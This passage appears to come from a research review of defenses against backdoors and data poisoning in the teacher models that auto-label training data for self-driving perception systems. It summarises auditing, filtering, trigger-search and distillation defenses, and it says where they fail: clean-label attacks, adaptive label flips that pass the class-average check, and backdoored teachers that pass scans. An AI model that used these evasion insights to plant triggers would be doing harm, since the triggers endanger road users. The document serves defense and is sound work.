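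The 3/r rule also assumes that the auditor notices every wrong label in the sample, and it doesn't apply to clean-label attacks, which have no wrong labels. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86 percent of the poisoned images that had altered pixels but correct labels.

### Comparing independent labelers

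Auditors can find planted errors with far less work if they check the examples on which two labelers disagree. Suppose a second offboard model labels the same 50 million examples, and each model errs on 1 percent of them for unrelated reasons. The models will disagree on about a million examples. If the second model labels striped vans correctly, all 225 planted errors are in that million, and a random audit of the disagreements needs about 13,000 examples instead of 670,000.

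Motional was already collecting such disagreements in 2021, but it used the offboard model's output as the training label. The comparison protects the student only if a person or a third model decides which label is correct.

Comparing two labelers exposes a fault only if they don't share it, as they might if both learned from one poisoned seed set. Comparing this year's teacher with last year's on the same older footage should expose a fault that entered with the new training data, but not one that both versions contain. The comparison could also fail if the new teacher trained on the old one's auto-labels. A labeler from an outside supplier would have a different seed set, but the company would have to trust that supplier.

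Comparing labels from separate camera and lidar networks would catch some triggers, such as the MOBA attack's reflective sign, which stands out only in lidar data. The networks would have to be separate because that attack also worked against one that combined both sensors. A trigger that shows up in both kinds of data, such as a cargo bag, could still make both networks produce wrong labels if the attacker had poisoned both seed sets.

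None of these comparisons helps with poison that every labeler labels correctly, such as patches scattered over fences or striped panels on properly boxed vans.

### Label checking by vision-language models

*AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar et al., 2025), from Mercedes-Benz's North American research arm, automates this kind of audit. An ordinary detector predicts boxes for each image, and the system flags places where a prediction and a label differ in class or have an IoU below 0.65. A vision-language model then checks a crop of the image with the box drawn on it to judge whether the box contains the named object and fits it well enough.

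To test the system, they altered KITTI's 2D box labels until about 30 percent of those in the test set were wrong. The table gives each vision-language model's recognition rate for the errors that the first step passed on.

| Model | Shifted box | Wrong class | Missing box | Extra box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 74% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1% | 57% | 99% | 80% |
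| Llama, 11 billion parameters | 14% | 38% | 89% | 52% |
| The same Llama after fine-tuning | 90% | 97% | 95% | 100% |

Without extra training, the models were poor at judging whether a box was in the right place. Vasa and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on correct and incorrect boxes, each with a written reason, and its judgment improved greatly. The complete system then found 92 percent of the errors, and 94 percent of the labels it rejected were wrong. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may judge positions better without fine-tuning.

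The system's alarms were less reliable when errors were rare. On the original KITTI labels it flagged 71 boxes, of which 39 were real mistakes that human labelers had missed, mostly boxes for objects that were completely hidden. The other 32, nearly half, were false alarms. Planted errors in a fleet-sized dataset would be thousands of times rarer, so almost every alarm would be for something other than a planted error.

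Random errors in the first detector's training data did little harm. On a larger driving dataset, nuImages, Vasa and colleagues trained that detector with 15 percent of the labels wrong. Only 19 percent of the errors it flagged were real, but the fine-tuned vision-language model raised that share to 78 percent while the system still found 77 percent of all the errors.

Vasa and colleagues warn that the first detector may learn a repeated error from the labels and then reproduce it, so the vision-language model never receives the case. A planted fault is such an error, so if a company trained the first detector on the same auto-labels it was used to check, the detector might miss the striped vans that the labels omit. Training it on labels from another source would reduce this risk. The vision-language model could also have its own backdoor, as the models in the BadVLMDriver experiments did.

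### Removing suspicious examples before training

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tried to clean data poisoned with FLIP, an attack that changes the labels but not the images. They changed 3 percent of CIFAR-10's labels, which made the classifier assign 94 to 99.7 percent of the triggered images to the attacker's class, depending on the pair of classes. One of their checks compares each training image with the 20 images whose features (a network's internal numerical description of an image) are closest to its own, and counts how many of the 20 have a different label.

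The network that supplied the features mattered more than the choice of check. Each check was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the attack that turned dogs into cats, the neighbor check scored 0.546 with features from a classifier trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels. It scored 0.995 with features from a classifier trained on the correct labels, so the problem was training on the poisoned labels, which led the classifier to adjust its features to fit the wrong labels and so hid them. This is a reason for driving companies not to audit auto-labels with features from a student trained on them.

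Dey and Islam then retrained the classifier on the data each defense kept. They compared SPECTRE, an older method that looks for statistical outliers in the poisoned classifier's features, with a check for whether an image's DINOv2 features match another class's average better than the average for its own label.

| Attack | Defense | Images deleted, of 50,000 | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
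| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class-average check | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class-average check | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The defense did worse on dogs because some dogs look like cats. An attacker could relabel 265 of the dog images as cats without most of their neighbors having a different label, but could not do this with any truck image and the label "deer". About a quarter of the attack also remained after the defense for the two other pairs of similar classes. Cyclists and pedestrians, or vans and trucks, are probably closer to dogs and cats than to trucks and deer.

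A better detection score didn't guarantee a safer model. On dogs and cats, Confident Learning, a well-known method for finding label errors, scored a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average check, 0.959 compared with 0.951. But when each method deleted the same number of images, the attack success rate was 67 percent after Confident Learning and 26 percent after the class-average check. Deletion also removes good data. Sorting images by the poisoned classifier's training loss takes almost no extra compute, but it would have had to delete about 29,000 correctly labeled images to catch 90 percent of the poison in the dog attack.

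Dey and Islam also gave the attacker the defender's scoring code. The attacker chose only label changes that would pass the class-average check, which then found 1.4 percent of them. The neighbor check found 58.5 percent of the same changes, but retraining on the data it kept did not produce a clearly safer model. Using only changes that would pass the class-average check made the attack much weaker. It succeeded 14 to 24 percent of the time in the retrained classifiers, and only four or five percentage points more often with no defense. Even a classifier trained on correct labels mistakes 6 percent of the triggered dogs for cats.

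A company could adapt the method to driving by cropping each auto-labeled object from the camera image and comparing its class with those of similar objects. This might catch a van labeled as construction material. But if hundreds of striped vans had the same wrong label, they might be one another's nearest neighbors and pass the check. The method also wouldn't catch a missing box, because there would be no label to compare.

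SAGE is for a defender who has already found some of the poisoned images. Han and colleagues trained its network on a separate image collection to place similar images close together. SAGE compares each training image with a small set of clean and poisoned images that experts have verified, and removes those that resemble the poisoned ones more. In all nine CIFAR-10 tests of attacks aimed at a single image, SAGE was given 20 clean images and two poisoned ones. It found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in each test and deleted at most 2 percent of the data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5 percent of the time.

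SAGE did less well against four clean-label backdoors, which succeeded 90 to 94 percent of the time without a defense and 13 to 46 percent of the time after SAGE. The two verified examples came from the same attack as the rest of the poison, so the method can't find an attack nobody has noticed. It would be most useful after an incident, when investigators have a few bad clips and need to find the others.

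*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) needs no examples of the poison. It trains a network to compress and then rebuild ordinary photographs. The network rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so the method looks for an image region where the rebuilt version differs unusually from the original. With a patch 25 pixels wide on an image 320 pixels wide, it scored an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97 on three datasets. With the same settings, it did little better than guessing on patches 15 pixels wide or smaller. A patch showing a banana was harder to detect than a checkerboard.

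AutoDetect correctly classified 95 percent of the images in one test set, half of which were poisoned. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean fleet footage, it would flag 2.5 million of 50 million examples, of which at most 500 would show a striped panel. Real streets also contain many high-contrast signs and panels. Liezenga and colleagues pasted in every patch by computer and did not retrain a detector on the cleaned data, so they don't know how much protection the method gives.

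AutoDetect also needs clean images to learn what is normal. Liezenga and colleagues used as few as 99, which people can check by hand. That check matters because Han and colleagues cite tests in which one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made another detection method perform worse than guessing.

### Searching the teacher for a trigger

Checking the teacher directly could stop a fault before it affects millions of labels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the largest organized effort to do this, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In successive rounds, teams submitted software to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and the evaluators scored it on models they had kept secret.

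The teams mainly used weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it worked much better on small models than on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computation, but it was arguably the most successful method in the rounds, especially as the models grew.

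ODSCAN and Django apply trigger inversion to object detectors. According to *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), both need the model's weights and training data. A company has these for a teacher it trained itself, but often lacks the training data for a teacher it downloaded.

The search is practical only if it can rule out most possible triggers in advance. ODSCAN assumes that the trigger is a small patch and that it makes the detector label objects of one particular class as another. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, found that ODSCAN fails against scene-level attacks, in which one trigger disrupts the detection of every object in view.

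Their own method, DistScan, looks for backdoors without searching for a trigger. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes and then discards the duplicates. DistScan runs the detector on clean images, counts the classes among the boxes proposed before duplicates are discarded, and compares each class's share with its share in the training data. A large difference suggests a backdoor, because planting one tends to change which classes the detector proposes even when no trigger is present. In tests on 288 camera detectors, DistScan distinguished backdoored models from clean ones 97 percent of the time on average, 27 percentage points better than the best earlier method.

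Those figures are probably optimistic for driving. Wang and colleagues set each method's decision threshold to whatever worked best on the models they were testing. They also kept only backdoors that reduced the detector's AP to below 0.05 when the trigger appeared. A backdoor that hides only vans with one kind of panel would change the detector's behavior much less, and might hardly affect the share of vans among its proposals.

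An offboard teacher would be harder to search than any of these detectors. Its input is a long recording from several sensors, so the trigger could be a cluster of lidar points or an object that appears several seconds later. Reese and colleagues report that adapting a detection method from one kind of AI to another took the teams a lot of work. They also found that models often have "natural" trojans, patterns that exploit a shortcut the model learned by itself. A search may therefore find patterns that nobody planted. These are still worth fixing, because a student can learn a shortcut from its teacher whether or not someone planted it.

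The SCAR attack showed that a teacher can pass a scan and still produce backdoored students, so a company would have to scan each student as well.

### Verifying the origin of weights and labels

A company can also check that nobody has altered a model file. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a proposal to compute a hash of the file at regular intervals. A hash is a short string computed from the whole file, and almost any change to the file changes the hash. If an intruder replaces the teacher's weights, the new hash will not match the stored one.

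The same check would detect edits made to the auto-label files after the teacher wrote them, as in FLIP. Without hashes, the company could rerun the teacher on a random sample and compare its output with the stored labels. If someone had changed 2 percent of the labels, a sample of 150 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one changed label. Both checks take little compute, but they fail if the attacker can also replace the stored hashes or the copy of the teacher.

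A matching hash proves only that the file is the one its maker released. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) uploaded a backdoored image classifier to Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, and downloaded it from another account. A student distilled from it also had the backdoor. The hashes would have matched because the uploader was the attacker. Reese and colleagues recommend checking where models and data come from, but only as one of several layers of defense.

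### Filtering what the student learns

Chen and colleagues then tried to keep the backdoor out of the student during distillation. Their method, RobustKD, applies to feature distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's internal features. They found that these features varied at least 30 percent more in backdoored teachers than in clean ones. RobustKD adds a correction that reduces this variation while preserving correct classifications, and the student learns from the corrected features.

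RobustKD was tested against two attacks designed to survive the transfer to a student. The attacks succeeded on 49 to 96 percent of triggered images in students trained with ordinary feature distillation, but on less than 11 percent with RobustKD in the main tests. RobustKD lowered the students' accuracy by about three points on average. A student with a design close to its teacher's still responded to 13 percent of triggered images. When the attacker planted the backdoor in a way that kept the variation low, 13 to 19 percent of the attack survived.

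RobustKD would not help much with auto-labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work when the student learns from the teacher's outputs, and boxes and heatmaps are outputs. The method also sets the strength of its correction by measuring how often the attack succeeds, which requires the trigger. A company that had the trigger could instead find the affected examples and correct their labels.

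Neural Attention Distillation repairs a backdoored model after training. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a teacher guiding the fine-tuning of a student on a small set of clean inputs. In the original method, the student is the backdoored model and the teacher is a copy of it that has already had some fine-tuning on clean data. The student learns to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher. A driving company could perhaps use an older detector as the teacher, if it was sure that detector was clean.

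According to Wang and colleagues, this method implicitly assumes that each input has one label, so it does not carry over to detectors, which label many objects at once. They make the same criticism of Fine-Pruning, which removes parts of a network that may contain the backdoor and then fine-tunes the rest. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) notes that an early version of pruning substantially reduced the model's accuracy.

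### What a human-labeled stage would remove

Further training on human labels is the defense that driving companies are most likely to have already. In one stage, for example, Waymo trained its STELLAR models for eight or nine passes over 600,000 human-labeled clips. How much this training would weaken a backdoor depends partly on whether the trigger appears in those clips.

If the trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 clips, about six of the 600,000 human-labeled clips contain it, each showing a striped van with a correct box. The student would see those six clips eight or nine times each, and 225 planted errors about once each. It is unclear which would have more effect, although later training tends to count for more. If the trigger occurs in one of every 1,000 clips, about 600 of the human-labeled clips contain it, which amounts to around 5,000 corrections against 22,500 errors. A common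 trigger therefore passes to the student more easily, but the human-labeled stage also corrects it more often. An attacker could avoid these corrections by putting out the panels only after people had finished labeling the clips for that stage.

If the trigger never appears in the human-labeled clips, the evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning on them removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean images nearly removed it in some of Ni and colleagues' tests, but the backdoors that Cheng and colleagues planted survived. The second result is closer to the case of a student model in a car because it comes from object detection. Neither study used anything like 600,000 clips, and the models, triggers and training settings all differed.

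One reason to expect such a backdoor to persist is that training changes a network's weights in proportion to its errors, and a backdoored detector makes few errors on ordinary vans. A higher learning rate would do more to disturb the weights that respond to the panel, but it could also damage the rest of what the detector has learned. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming a model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

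The final, human-labeled stage could even strengthen the fault. If a dishonest annotation firm poisoned the seed set and the company reused those clips in the final stage, the student would learn the fault first from the teacher's labels and then from the human ones. The STELLAR paper does not state whether the 600,000 clips include those used to train the labeler. Buying the final-stage labels from a different firm would prevent one dishonest firm from poisoning both stages.

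A company that knows the trigger has a much better option. It can record vans with striped panels from many angles, have people label them, and add them to the final training stage. Training then corrects the detector's errors on these vans. Varying the panels would be wise, since a student's backdoor may respond to a wider or narrower range of inputs than its teacher's. If the fault survives these measures, the car still has the company's onboard checks, such as Waymo's validation layer, provided that they detect objects independently.

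### What standards and rules ask

The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is non-binding guidance. It classifies poisoning attacks, including backdoors and clean-label attacks, by what the attacker controls and wants. It also discusses defenses, such as cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting finished models, and their limits. It doesn't set a maximum share of poisoned data or a minimum audit.

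ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, calls for developers to set safety requirements for their datasets and to check the data against them throughout its life, including whether it is accurate, representative and traceable. It mainly covers data that is wrong or incomplete by accident, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity engineering. A dataset of 50 million examples could contain 225 planted errors and still meet sensible targets for average label accuracy.

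UN Regulation 155 binds carmakers in the countries that apply it, which include Japan and the members of the European Union but not the United States. It requires a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks over a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. Its list of threats covers attacks through a manufacturer's servers and tampering with a vehicle's software, but doesn't specifically mention neural network training data. A regulator could reasonably treat a poisoned labeling model as a supply-chain risk, but the regulation doesn't describe how to look for one.
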